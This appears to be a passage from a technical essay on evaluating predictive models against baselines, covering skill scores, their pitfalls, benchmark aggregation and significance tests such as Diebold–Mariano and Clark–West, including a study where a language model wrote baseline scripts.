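There is a good case for always reporting the trivial baseline. It takes almost no compute to run and leaves little room for choices that favour the author's model. Different studies can also use the same one. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues describe a trade-off between adopting a stronger benchmark and keeping one that everybody already uses. The strongest constant prediction is also well defined, because the loss and the test cases determine it completely.

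A stronger baseline is useful because a model can beat a trivial rule by learning what everyone in the field already knows. *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (Knaff and Landsea, 1997) makes this case for forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. In September 1987 one region of that ocean was 2.03°C warmer than normal. By January 1988 the excess had fallen to 0.75°C. A persistence forecast would have kept it at 0.75°C, but within months the Pacific had swung to the cold phase, La Niña. Any model that predicted cooling, or even a return to normal, would have beaten persistence, and anyone who had noticed the trend could have done the same.

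Knaff and Landsea therefore built a stronger baseline from 43 years of records. For each starting month and forecast range, they fitted a regression using at most four of 14 possible predictors, which included recent temperatures and trends in several parts of the Pacific and an index of air pressure. They estimated that, in future use, this scheme would explain up to 41% of the variance for the main El Niño region three seasons ahead, compared with 17% for persistence. They called it the optimal "no-skill" forecast and proposed that a model that failed to beat it should count as having no skill.

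One objection is that this process has no natural end. If four predictors are allowed, an evaluator could allow ten, then interactions between them, then a small neural network, until the reference is as elaborate as the models being compared with it. "No skill" would then mean only "worse than the best competitor". Knaff and Landsea's stopping rule required each predictor to be statistically significant and to add at least 2.5% to the variance explained, but someone else could reasonably have set other limits. Voyant and colleagues try to limit the problem by requiring that a reference method work with whatever type of data is available, need no specialist knowledge to implement, and be the most accurate of the methods that meet those two conditions. They prefer a very simple method to an elaborate one that is only slightly better.

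A regression that combines ocean temperatures and air pressure has learned something about El Niño, so a model that merely equals it has too, and the objection seems right that "no skill" is a poor description of either. But that doesn't seem to be a reason to avoid the comparison. It is still informative to report that a model scores worse than a regression with four predictors, wherever one draws the line for skill, provided that the evaluator names the regression. Jolliffe and Stephenson similarly suggest dropping the word "skill" and simply giving the scores of the competing systems.

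### Baselines written by a language model

Simple baselines take work, and the people best placed to do it are those who developed the model under test, who gain little from a strong rival. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tried giving the job to a language model. The researchers collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had presented a new deep-learning method. The tasks ranged from predicting the solubility of organic compounds to inferring finger forces from nerve signals. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs, without the test answers, and wrote a single script. The script had 30 minutes to run on ordinary processors, with no internet access and no pre-trained networks. They repeated this five times per task.

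They measured the results with a ratio they call simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a constant, such as the training mean, or from a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. The baseline has a strength of 0 if it does no better than the trivial score and 1 if it equals the published deep-learning model. The general skill score in the next section has the same form, with a perfect score in place of the published one. Across the 36 tasks, the strength of the median attempt had a median of 0.955 and a mean of 0.857. On 12 tasks the baseline matched or exceeded the published model.

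Another experiment, on nine tasks, suggests that the zero point is in the right place. The median strength was 0.88 when the language model had the full data and the text of the paper. It fell to 0.17 when the model had no training data, and to 0.00 when it also had no test inputs and could offer little more than a constant or an educated guess.

These baselines were not all simple. The instructions specified a "reasonable" baseline, and only time and hardware limits kept it small. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. A strength near 1 therefore shows that a modest amount of standard modelling, in some cases deep learning, was enough.

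The other 23 of the 180 attempts crashed before making predictions, and the headline figures exclude them. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. All six tasks with a strength below one half had at least one crash. All six also supplied raw sequences or molecular structures instead of tables of measurements, although the baselines did well on several other tasks with raw inputs.

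Another concern is that the documentation included the published score in at least 23 of the 36 tasks, so the language model often had a target to reach. The score revealed none of the test answers, and an audit found no script in the main experiment that used it. Four of the tasks also appeared in the nine-task experiment, where the language model did not read the documentation, and results were about the same on three of them. On the fourth, the finger forces, strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The documentation for that task recommended fitting a separate model for each subject and direction of movement, so the baseline probably got weaker because it lacked this good design advice. Claude's training data may also have included some of the papers or datasets, which the audit could not check.

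The comparisons for 13 tasks did not follow the rule about identical test cases, because the published figure was a single number from a study that had used several splits of the data, while the baseline ran on only one. Ellington and colleagues also used the published scores instead of rerunning the deep-learning models under the same limits.

The ratio needs careful interpretation because it depends on how bad the trivial predictor is. In one task, on the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor had an error of 11.2 and the published model 0.254. A baseline with an error of 0.8 would have a strength of 95%, even though its error is more than three times the published model's. In the solubility task, the two errors were 1.10 and 0.95, so a baseline with an error only 8% higher than the published model's would have a strength below 50%. A median of 95.5% therefore doesn't mean that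 the baselines were typically within a few per cent of the published accuracy.

The 12 ties and wins don't have this problem because they hold regardless of the trivial score. They suggest that the new method was not needed to reach its reported accuracy on those tasks. All 36 published models beat the trivial predictor, most by a wide margin, so the ties and wins are not evidence of degenerate solutions.

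## Skill scores: measuring improvement over a baseline

A skill score expresses the comparison with a baseline as one number. Let S be the model's score, B the baseline's score and P the score of a perfect forecast, all on the same metric and the same cases. Then

skill = (S − B) / (P − B)

The numerator is the model's improvement over the baseline, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. A perfect model has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. If the metric is an error, a perfect forecast scores 0 and the formula shortens to 1 − S/B.

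EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, gives the example of a standard temperature forecast that is wrong by 2 degrees on average. A forecaster with a skill of 0.25 has an average error 25% smaller, or 1.5 degrees. The skill score depends on the error metric. If a model's mean squared error is 64% of the baseline's, its skill is 0.36, but its root-mean-square error is 80% of the baseline's, which gives a skill of only 0.20.

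### Squared error and probabilities

With squared error as the metric and the mean of the test targets as the baseline, the skill score is the out-of-sample R²:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the targets) = R²

Many people also use the name R² for the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. The two are equal for a linear regression with an intercept on its own training data, but on new data a model's predictions can correlate well with the outcomes and still have a negative skill score.

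The same formula works with any other baseline. On a series where neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier model with an error of 0.8s² has a skill of 0.20 against either climatology or persistence, but −0.07 against the average of the two forecasts.

For probability forecasts, the usual choice is the Brier skill score, with a constant forecast of the base rate π as the baseline:

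Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score) / π(1 − π)

Finley's tornado forecasts, restated as probabilities of 28% after a warning and 0.9% otherwise, have a skill of 0.14.

### Correcting accuracy for chance

JWGFVR's guide gives a made-up year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct forecasts of no rain. The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. Always forecasting "no rain" would have been right on 260 days, so the skill score relative to the best constant forecast is (304 − 260)/(365 − 260) = 0.42.

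The Heidke skill score uses a different baseline, a random guesser who says "rain" as often as the forecaster did. If it rains on a share a of days and the forecaster says "rain" on a share b, guesses unrelated to the weather are right with probability

E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

and the score is (accuracy − E)/(1 − E). Here a is 0.288 and b is 0.329, so E is 0.573 and the Heidke score is 0.61. Statisticians know the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people who label the same items agree beyond chance.

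The Peirce skill score is the share of events that the forecaster predicted minus the share of non-events for which the forecaster gave a false alarm. For the rain forecasts, it is 82/105 − 38/260 = 0.63. The score equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is the skill score for balanced accuracy with 50% as the baseline.

Gilbert's proposal for Finley's table also survives as a score:

Gilbert score = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

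The table below shows all four scores for Finley's forecasts and for those of a hypothetical forecaster who warned of a tornado on 1,401 of the 2,803 occasions, including all 51 on which one occurred.

| | Finley | Warns half the time | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 51.8% | 98.2% |
| Skill against the best constant | −0.86 | −25.5 | 0 |
| Heidke (Cohen's kappa) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |
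| Gilbert | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0 |

Every constant answer, including "always tornado", gets 0 on both the Heidke and Peirce scores, so a clearly positive value on either is evidence that a classifier's answers vary with the outcome. A classifier can get such a value without being more accurate than a constant answer, as Finley's first two scores show.

The imaginary rival gets almost the same Peirce score as Finley, even though about 96% of its warnings are false alarms. Because tornadoes are rare, its 1,350 false alarms are only about half of the non-events, and catching the 23 tornadoes Finley missed makes up for them in the score. Whether the extra warnings are worthwhile depends on the cost of a warning, which none of these scores includes.

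### MASE

Forecasters who work with many time series need a measure that doesn't depend on units. Percentage errors are the obvious candidate, but they divide by the actual value and become infinite when it is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that many of the measures in use broke down in common situations like this, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard:

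MASE = (model's mean absolute error on the test period) / (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training period)

The denominator is the past error of a naive forecast. That forecast is persistence when m = 1, and the seasonal naive forecast when m = 12 on monthly data. The measure can still fail on a series that hardly changes, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Mayer and Yang describe MASE as a more restricted relative of a skill score, but 1 − MASE doesn't measure a model's skill over the naive forecast in the test period, because MASE divides the model's test error by the naive forecast's training error. Suppose a price moved by 2 a day on average during training and by 1 a day during a calm test period. A model with a test error of 1.5 has a MASE of 0.75, which looks like a 25% improvement. Persistence has a test error of 1 and a MASE of 0.5, so the model's actual skill against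 it is 1 − 1.5/1 = −0.5.

The denominator can also use a different forecast range from the model. With m = 1, it always measures the error of forecasts one step ahead, even if the model predicts several steps ahead. In a random walk with normally distributed steps, persistence has twice the absolute error four steps ahead that it has one step ahead, so its own MASE is about 2. A model that scores 1.6 at four steps has therefore beaten the naive forecast by 20%. Both problems can be solved by also calculating the naive forecast's MASE on the test period and comparing the model's MASE with it.

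### What a skill score is made of

In 1988 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who also reconstructed the Finley affair, split the squared-error skill score into three parts. Let the outcomes have mean ȳ and standard deviation s, let the forecasts have mean f̄ and standard deviation u, and let r be the correlation between the two. The mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their mean:

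MSE = u² + s² − 2rus + (f̄ − ȳ)²

If the baseline is climatology, taken as the mean of the test outcomes, its error is s². Dividing by s² and subtracting from 1 gives

skill = 2r(u/s) − (u/s)² − ((f̄ − ȳ)/s)²

= r² − (r − u/s)² − ((f̄ − ȳ)/s)²

The squared correlation r² is the skill the forecasts would have after the best linear correction, which multiplies them all by one number and adds another. Murphy and Epstein (1989, *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*) therefore regard a squared correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill.

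The middle term penalizes forecasts with the wrong spread. It is zero when u = rs, so the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes do, and the weaker the correlation, the less they should vary. Unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes (u = s) have a skill of 2r − 1, which is negative when the correlation is below 0.5. Persistence is such a forecast, so it needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat climatology.

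The last term penalizes bias. It is the squared difference between the average forecast and the average outcome, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The documentation of climpred, a software package for evaluating climate predictions, calls this term "unconditional bias" and the wrong spread "conditional bias".

| Forecasts | r² | Spread penalty | Bias penalty | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
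| Ten days of temperatures | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Constant at the mean outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.5, realistic spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.5, spread halved | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| r = 0.9, best spread, one standard deviation too high | 0.81 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| Finley, "yes" = 1 and "no" = 0 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 0.02 | −0.90 |
| Finley, 28% and 0.9% | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

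The temperatures in the top row are a small sample from JWGFVR's guide. The next two rows matter most for finding degenerate solutions. Both forecasts have a skill of 0, so an evaluator who sees only the skill score can't tell them apart. But one is a constant, while the other contains information, and halving its spread would raise its skill to 0.25. (A constant's correlation is undefined because its standard deviation is zero, but the formula works if r is set to 0.)

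Finley's forecasts show the same problem in a more extreme form. The decomposition applies to them if a "yes" counts as a probability of 100% and a "no" as 0%, because the Brier score is a squared error. Nearly all of the lost skill comes from the spread penalty, because his forecasts moved between 0% and 100% when the evidence justified moving only between 0.9% and 28%. He also warned about twice as often as tornadoes occurred, but this bias reduced his skill very little.

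A nearly constant model can also have a high potential skill. If its predictions are perfectly correlated with the outcomes but deviate from the mean only a twentieth as far, r² is 1 while the skill is 0.10. This model needs rescaling, whereas no linear correction can raise a model with r² near 0 much above the baseline. The sign of r also needs checking, because predictions that consistently move in the opposite direction to the outcomes have a high r² too.

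Mayer and Yang build a skill score on this idea for forecasts that developers have tuned to a metric other than squared error. Their baseline is the best mixture of climatology and persistence. If γ is the correlation between outcomes that lie one forecast range apart, its root-mean-square error is s√(1 − γ²), and the potential skill is

1 − √((1 − r²)/(1 − γ²))

A test of potential skill used a year of day-ahead solar power forecasts from 32,400 versions of a physical model. The version with the lowest squared error had an actual skill of 36.1%, and the version with the lowest absolute error had 33.7%. Their potential skills were 36.4% and 36.1%, so most of the gap in actual skill came from how the developers had tuned the forecasts. Some other versions also had a high potential skill but were so biased that both their squared and absolute errors were large. Potential skill seems most useful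 when reported with actual skill, since a user who receives the uncorrected forecasts gets the bias too. Anyone who corrects the forecasts should fit the correction on other data, because r² assumes the best correction for the test cases themselves.

### False skill from pooled data

A forecaster knows only how often it rains in each of two towns, 10% of days in one and 90% in the other, and always forecasts those rates. The forecaster's Brier skill score is 0.64 if the baseline is the pooled base rate, and 0 if it is each town's own base rate. Only the second score measures whether the forecaster can tell wet days from dry days within a town.

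In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) simulated this problem on two imaginary islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Each day's temperature and its forecast were drawn independently at random from the island's own climate. The event to predict was a temperature above zero. When the islands had the same climate, the Brier skill score, the Gilbert score and a score based on the ROC curve (which plots hits against false alarms at different thresholds) were all near 0. As one island became warmer and the other colder, all three scores rose, until the random forecasts looked almost perfect. With random forecasts scoring that high, real differences between good and mediocre forecasts would be hard to see.

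In another simulation by Hamill and Juras, pooling the data from two islands gave one island most of the weight. The forecasts were worthless on the first island and had a correlation of 0.9 with the temperature on the second. The Gilbert scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19, close to their average. Hamill and Juras then made temperatures on the second island vary three times as much, which made the event, a temperature above 2, about nine times as common there. The second island's score rose from 0.42 to 0.53, while the pooled score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, even though half of the forecasts were still worthless. More than 98% of the pooled hits now came from the second island.

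The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February forecasts of at least 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The Gilbert score was 0.415 when they pooled every location, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell, scored each group and averaged the results.

They suggest scoring groups with similar base rates separately, or redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example "warmer than the local median". Separate scoring needs enough cases in each group and, if possible, a base rate from independent data. They also recommend checking that the climatological forecast scores 0 under the same calculation before scoring a model, a check that suits any evaluation.

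Even with a fair baseline in every group, an overall skill score isn't the average of the groups' skill scores. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, show that

overall skill = Σ (share of cases in group) × (skill in group) × (baseline error in group / overall baseline error)

In their example, two groups have the same number of cases, but the baseline's error is 0.26 in one and 2.70 in the other. The model's skill is 0.15 in the easy group, 0.08 in the hard group, and 0.09 overall. Halving the model's error in the easy group raises that group's skill to 0.58 but the overall skill only to 0.13, whereas halving it in the hard group raises the overall skill to 0.51. If the model collapsed to the baseline on every easy case, its overall skill would therefore fall only from 0.09 to 0.07, but its skill in the easy group would fall from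 0.15 to 0.

### Problems with the denominator

A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but the Brier skill score is not when the base rate comes from the test cases. Jolliffe and Stephenson raised this problem for small samples.

Suppose a test has ten cases, and among the first nine there was one event. The forecaster thinks the tenth has a 50% chance. If the event happens, the test base rate will be 0.2 and the baseline's Brier score 0.16. If it doesn't, they will be 0.1 and 0.09. An error made when nothing happens therefore counts for more, because the calculation divides it by a smaller number. The forecaster's expected penalty for reporting p is proportional to

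0.5(1 − p)²/0.16 + 0.5p²/0.09

which is lowest at p = 0.36. The forecaster does best by reporting 36% while believing 50%. With a thousand cases and a similar base rate, the best report is 49.8%, so the problem is serious only in small tests, and a base rate from earlier data avoids it altogether.

Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a score for probabilities can't be both proper and equitable, where equitable means that all constant forecasts have the same expected score. Let a forecast of p cost S₁(p) if the event happens and S₀(p) if it doesn't. For a proper score, the expected cost must be lowest when p equals the forecaster's belief, so

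(1 − p)S₀′(p) + pS₁′(p) = 0 for every p

For an equitable score, the expected cost of a constant forecast must not change with p when the base rate is π, so

(1 − π)S₀′(p) + πS₁′(p) = 0 for every p

The first condition makes the ratio S₀′/S₁′ vary with p and the second keeps it fixed, so no score can satisfy both. The proof covers scores that are averages over separate cases. As a result, a score of 0 means different things for labels and probabilities. Every constant label has a Heidke score of 0, but if the base rate is 10%, a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier skill score of −1.8. A model with a strongly negative Brier skill score may therefore have collapsed to the wrong constant.

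Small denominators also make skill scores unstable. Suppose an event occurs in one of 100 cases. A constant forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099. If a forecaster says 1% in 99 cases but 50% in one case when the event doesn't occur, that one forecast lowers their skill score from 0 to −0.25, a drop equal to a quarter of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

Because skill can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, one very negative score can dominate an average. If a model has a skill of 0.5 at nine sites and −8 at a tenth, where the baseline is nearly perfect, its average skill is −0.35.

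In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) shows that dividing by the baseline's error also introduces a bias. He considers two forecasters whose errors are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so neither is better. Over N cases, the expected squared-error skill of one against the other is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten cases and −0.02 for a hundred. The bias is negative because a baseline error that is low by chance raises the ratio of errors by more than one that is high by the same amount lowers it. In simulations, he also found biases in skill scores based on the Brier score and log loss.

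Wheatcroft also objects that a perfect score is often unattainable. If the inputs explain only 1% of the variance of the outcomes, the best possible model has a skill of 0.01 against climatology, and a reader who takes 1 as the target will think the model has failed. Using the score of the best possible probability forecast in the denominator would be better, but hardly anyone knows that score. He recommends reporting the difference between the two scores, which has no such bias and keeps the units of the score.

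That advice works well for a single task but is harder to follow across many, because differences in different units, such as 3 megawatts and 200 hospital admissions, can't be meaningfully averaged.

### Combining many tasks

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a forecasting benchmark that has to solve this problem. It has 100 tasks from 96 datasets in seven fields, including energy, retail and health. In 46 tasks, the models also receive covariates, which are related data such as prices or the weather. In each task, a model makes forecasts from up to 20 dates, each covering a period that suits the application, such as 168 hours for electricity demand. The benchmark uses MASE for single-valued forecasts and the scaled quantile loss, which is scaled similarly, for forecasts of a range of possible values.

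The baseline is the seasonal naive forecast. For each task, the benchmark divides the model's error by the baseline's, limits the ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and takes the geometric mean of the ratios over all R tasks:

skill = 1 − exp( (1/R) Σ ln(model's error / baseline's error) )

When a task has only one series and one test period, the scaling in MASE cancels out of the ratio, leaving a comparison of absolute errors on the same cases.

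If a model's error is half the baseline's on one task and twice the baseline's on another, the geometric mean of the two error ratios is 1, so the model and the baseline score equally. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would make the model look 25% worse than the baseline. Swapping the model and the baseline would also give 1.25, so each would look worse than the other.

The geometric mean also makes the ranking independent of the baseline. Its logarithm is the model's average log error minus the baseline's, so changing the baseline shifts every model's value by the same amount and preserves their order. With the arithmetic mean, changing the baseline can change the ranking. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 2 and 1. Against a baseline with errors of 1 and 4, the average ratio is 0.75 for A and 1.13 for B. Against a baseline with errors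 of 4 and 1, these averages are reversed. The geometric mean gives a tie in both cases.

The limits on the ratio, called clipping, reduce the effect of extreme cases. Without them, a single task with zero error would give a model a perfect overall score, however badly it did elsewhere. They also ensure that a disastrous result on one task out of 100 can multiply the average ratio by at most 100^(1/100), or about 1.05, and they keep the overall skill between −99 and 0.99. The ranking is independent of the baseline only if no ratio reaches a limit, so a baseline that is almost perfect on some tasks could still affect it.

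Shchur and colleagues also report a win rate, the probability that a model has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. A tie counts as half a win. If every model has a result on every task, win rates put models in the same order as their average rank or their Elo ratings. But win rates don't reflect the size of a win, and they change when somebody adds a new model to the benchmark.

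Skill and win rate can rank models differently. On the scaled quantile loss, AutoETS, an automatic version of a classical smoothing method, has a win rate of 33.0%, compared with 19.6% for the seasonal naive forecast. But its skill is −26.8%, so its typical error is about 1.27 times the baseline's. For both figures to hold, it must lose heavily on some tasks. Its skill on MASE is +2.3%, which suggests that its main problem is its uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of statistical methods also has a higher win rate than CatBoost, a model made of decision trees (45.5% against 34.4%), but a lower skill (20.7% against 23.0%). Both rankings are valid, and which one matters more depends on how the model will be used. Someone who will use it on a single new task may care most about how often it wins, while someone who will run it on thousands of series has more reason to worry about rare large errors.

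Part of a model's overall score may not come from its own forecasts. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark uses the seasonal naive forecast's error instead, so the model's skill on that task is 0. If its developers report that it trained on a task's data, the benchmark uses the error of Chronos-Bolt, a pre-trained model that had not trained on any of the tasks' data. This applied to Moirai-2.0 on 28 of the 100 tasks. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks whose data any other model had reportedly trained on, the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same.

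For detecting degenerate solutions, the skill score has the advantage of a fixed zero. A model that had learned only to repeat the last season would have a skill score of 0 regardless of which other models were evaluated. Its overall win rate would be about 20% among the current models and would rise if weaker ones were added. A win rate against the seasonal naive forecast alone also has a natural reference point, 50%, which this model would reach by tying on every task.

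## Testing whether the improvement is real

A model that has learned nothing can still get a positive skill score by luck, especially on a small test. Suppose a model answers 33 of 100 four-choice questions correctly. A random guesser has a one in four chance on each question and gets 25 right on average. The probability that the guesser gets k or more right comes from the binomial distribution:

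P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(100, j) × 0.25ʲ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 100

Here C(100, j) is the number of ways to pick the j questions that the guesser gets right. For k = 33 the sum is the p-value, 0.045, which is just under the conventional limit of 5%. A score of 32 would have a p-value of 0.069 and would not pass. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation.

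The calculation counts only high scores. Evaluators who would also have reported a surprisingly low score should add the probability of the low scores at least as unlikely as the observed score (17 or fewer), which raises the p-value to 0.082.

Passing this test rules out random guessing but not a constant answer. Picking letters at random gets 25 right answers on average, whatever the answer key, as Yauney and Mimno note in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024). But if C is the right answer to 30 of the questions, a model that always answers C scores 30.

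### Two sets of answers to the same questions

To compare the model with a baseline that always answers C, we need to know which questions each got right. Suppose both are right on 10 questions, only the model is right on 23, only the baseline is right on 20, and both are wrong on the other 47. Only the 43 questions on which they differ can show which is more accurate. If neither were better, each of those 43 would be like a coin toss, and 43 tosses give 23 or more heads 38% of the time. The model beats random guessing, but there is no good evidence that it is more accurate than always answering C.

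This is an exact version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend it for checking whether a language model has lost accuracy after being compressed to make it cheaper to run. Suppose the original and the compressed model each get about half of 1,000 questions right and disagree on 100 of them, with the original right on 62 and the compressed model on 38. The gap is 2.4 percentage points. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 2.2 points, and the gap looks like noise. The paired standard error, which depends only on the share of disagreements, is √(0.1/1,000), or 1 point, and the exact p-value is 0.01. With a paired test, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a drop of only 0.79 points in one compressed model to real damage (p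 = 0.00002).

The same idea works for any loss. For each case i, the loss differential is

dᵢ = (baseline's loss on case i) − (model's loss on case i)

A positive average d means the model had a lower average loss than the baseline. The variance of d is the sum of the variances of the two losses minus twice their covariance, so pairing reduces the standard error when the same cases are hard for both methods. Pairing makes almost no difference in the example with the letter C, where the model's right answers overlap with the constant baseline's about as often as expected by chance. If one method tends to fail where the other succeeds, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, and an unpaired test overstates the evidence.

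Finley's tornado forecasts differ from the constant "no tornado" only on his 100 warnings, where he was right 28 times and the constant 72 times. If a fair coin decided which was right each time, the constant would do this well only about once in 160,000 trials, so its lead in accuracy was not luck. But with his warnings restated as probabilities, Finley beats the base rate in Brier score by 2.9 standard errors. Both calculations treat the 2,803 forecasts as independent, which is doubtful because one storm system can bring tornadoes to several districts on the same day.

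### The Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasts of a time series have the same problem. Suppose an economist forecasts growth over the following year every quarter. Consecutive forecasts share three quarters, so a single unexpected shock affects four errors in a row. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test that allows for this correlation between errors and works with almost any loss function.

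Take T forecasts, each h steps ahead, and let d̄ be the average loss differential. The sample autocovariance at lag k measures how far differentials k steps apart move together:

γₖ = (1/T) Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ₖ − d̄)

Errors of good h-step forecasts can overlap up to lag h − 1, so the variance that matters for the average is

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

and the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/T)

If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, this statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

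In short series the test finds too many differences. V measures deviations from the sample's own average, which makes it too small. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies DM by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal.

Suppose 40 of the economist's forecasts beat the baseline by an average of 0.8, with γ₀ = 4 and autocovariances of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 at the next three lags. Ignoring the overlap gives a statistic of 0.8/√(4/40) = 2.5 and a p-value of about 1%. Accounting for the overlap raises V to 12, which lowers the statistic to 1.46 and raises the p-value to 14%. The small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by 0.91, which gives 1.33 and a p-value of 19%.

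V can even be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. This happens often with forecasts several steps ahead in small samples, as Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse showed in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (2017). The test also assumes that the average differential stays the same over time. If a model beats persistence in calm years and loses in turbulent ones, measuring every differential from one overall average counts the change as noise and inflates V. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) studies this case.

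No formula can make up for a test period that is too short. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues found in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) that researchers in that field seldom ran significance tests. Several deep learning papers used test periods of a few weeks, and one used a single day. A week has 168 hourly prices, but they are strongly correlated, and the week may not include a holiday. Lago and colleagues recommend a test period of at least a year.

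### When the model contains the baseline

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. For example, a constant forecast is a regression with an intercept and all other coefficients set to zero. Trivial baselines are often nested in the models they are compared with, which is a problem for the Diebold–Mariano test.

Suppose the target is pure noise with mean zero and variance σ². The baseline always predicts 0, and the larger model predicts bx, with b estimated from n training cases. The true b is 0, but the estimate will be slightly off, so the model's expected squared error on a new case is

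σ² + E[(bx)²] ≈ σ²(1 + 1/n)

Fitting k useless predictors to n cases makes a model's mean squared error on new data larger than the baseline's by a fraction of about k/n, so 20 useless predictors fitted on 200 cases raise it by roughly a tenth. Clark and West analysed this effect in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis* (2004). If the predictors are useless, the baseline's error minus the model's should be negative on average, so a test that uses zero as the null value is biased towards the baseline. A model that only ties with the constant baseline may therefore have found some predictive signal.

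Clark and West correct for this by adding back the squared distance between the two forecasts. With baseline forecast ŷ₀, model forecast ŷ₁ and errors e₀ and e₁, the adjusted differential is

f = e₀² − [e₁² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₀)²]

Since e₀ − e₁ = ŷ₁ − ŷ₀, this simplifies to

f = 2e₀(ŷ₁ − ŷ₀)

The average of f is positive when the model tends to depart from the baseline in the direction of the baseline's error. The evaluator divides this average by its standard error and uses a one-sided test, in which a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

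A model can therefore pass the Clark–West test and still forecast worse than the baseline. Suppose outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with them and a standard deviation of 0.3. The model's mean squared error is 1.03, which is 3% worse than always predicting 0. But f averages 0.06, and with 1,000 independent cases the expected Clark–West statistic is about 3.1. The forecasts contain information but vary three times as much as they should. The Clark–West test detects what Murphy's decomposition calls potential skill, rather than the actual skill that the Diebold–Mariano test detects.

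If two models are nested and the larger one's extra predictors are useless, more training data brings their forecasts closer together until the differentials and their variance both vanish. The Diebold–Mariano statistic then divides one vanishing number by another and no longer follows a normal distribution, as Pitarakis explains in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020). The general form of the Clark–West statistic is also only approximately normal, though the approximation works reasonably well in practice. Pitarakis keeps some variance in the difference by averaging the two models' errors over slightly different stretches of the test period. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (2024), instead add a small random perturbation to the statistic.

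In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White published a test of a different hypothesis, that two forecasting methods are equally accurate as people use them, including the error from estimating parameters on limited data. The forecaster refits each model on a moving window of fixed length, so the estimation error never disappears and the two models never become identical. Suppose one predictor explains 1% of the variance of the outcomes. Estimating its coefficient from 50 cases adds about 2% to the squared error, so forecasting a constant is more accurate. With 100 cases the two methods are equally accurate, and with 1,000 the regression is better by nearly the full 1%. At a window of 100, Giacomini and White's hypothesis is therefore true, even though Clark and West's hypothesis that the predictor is useless is false. Giacomini and White's test suits someone deciding whether to use the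 forecasts, while Clark and West's suits someone checking whether the inputs contain a signal. Giacomini and White's method can also test whether something known in advance, such as recent volatility, predicts which forecast will be more accurate.

Most evaluations of neural networks train a model once and then freeze it. Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts regardless of how they were produced, so it is suited to testing whether that particular network beats the baseline on new data, but it can't show whether another training run would.

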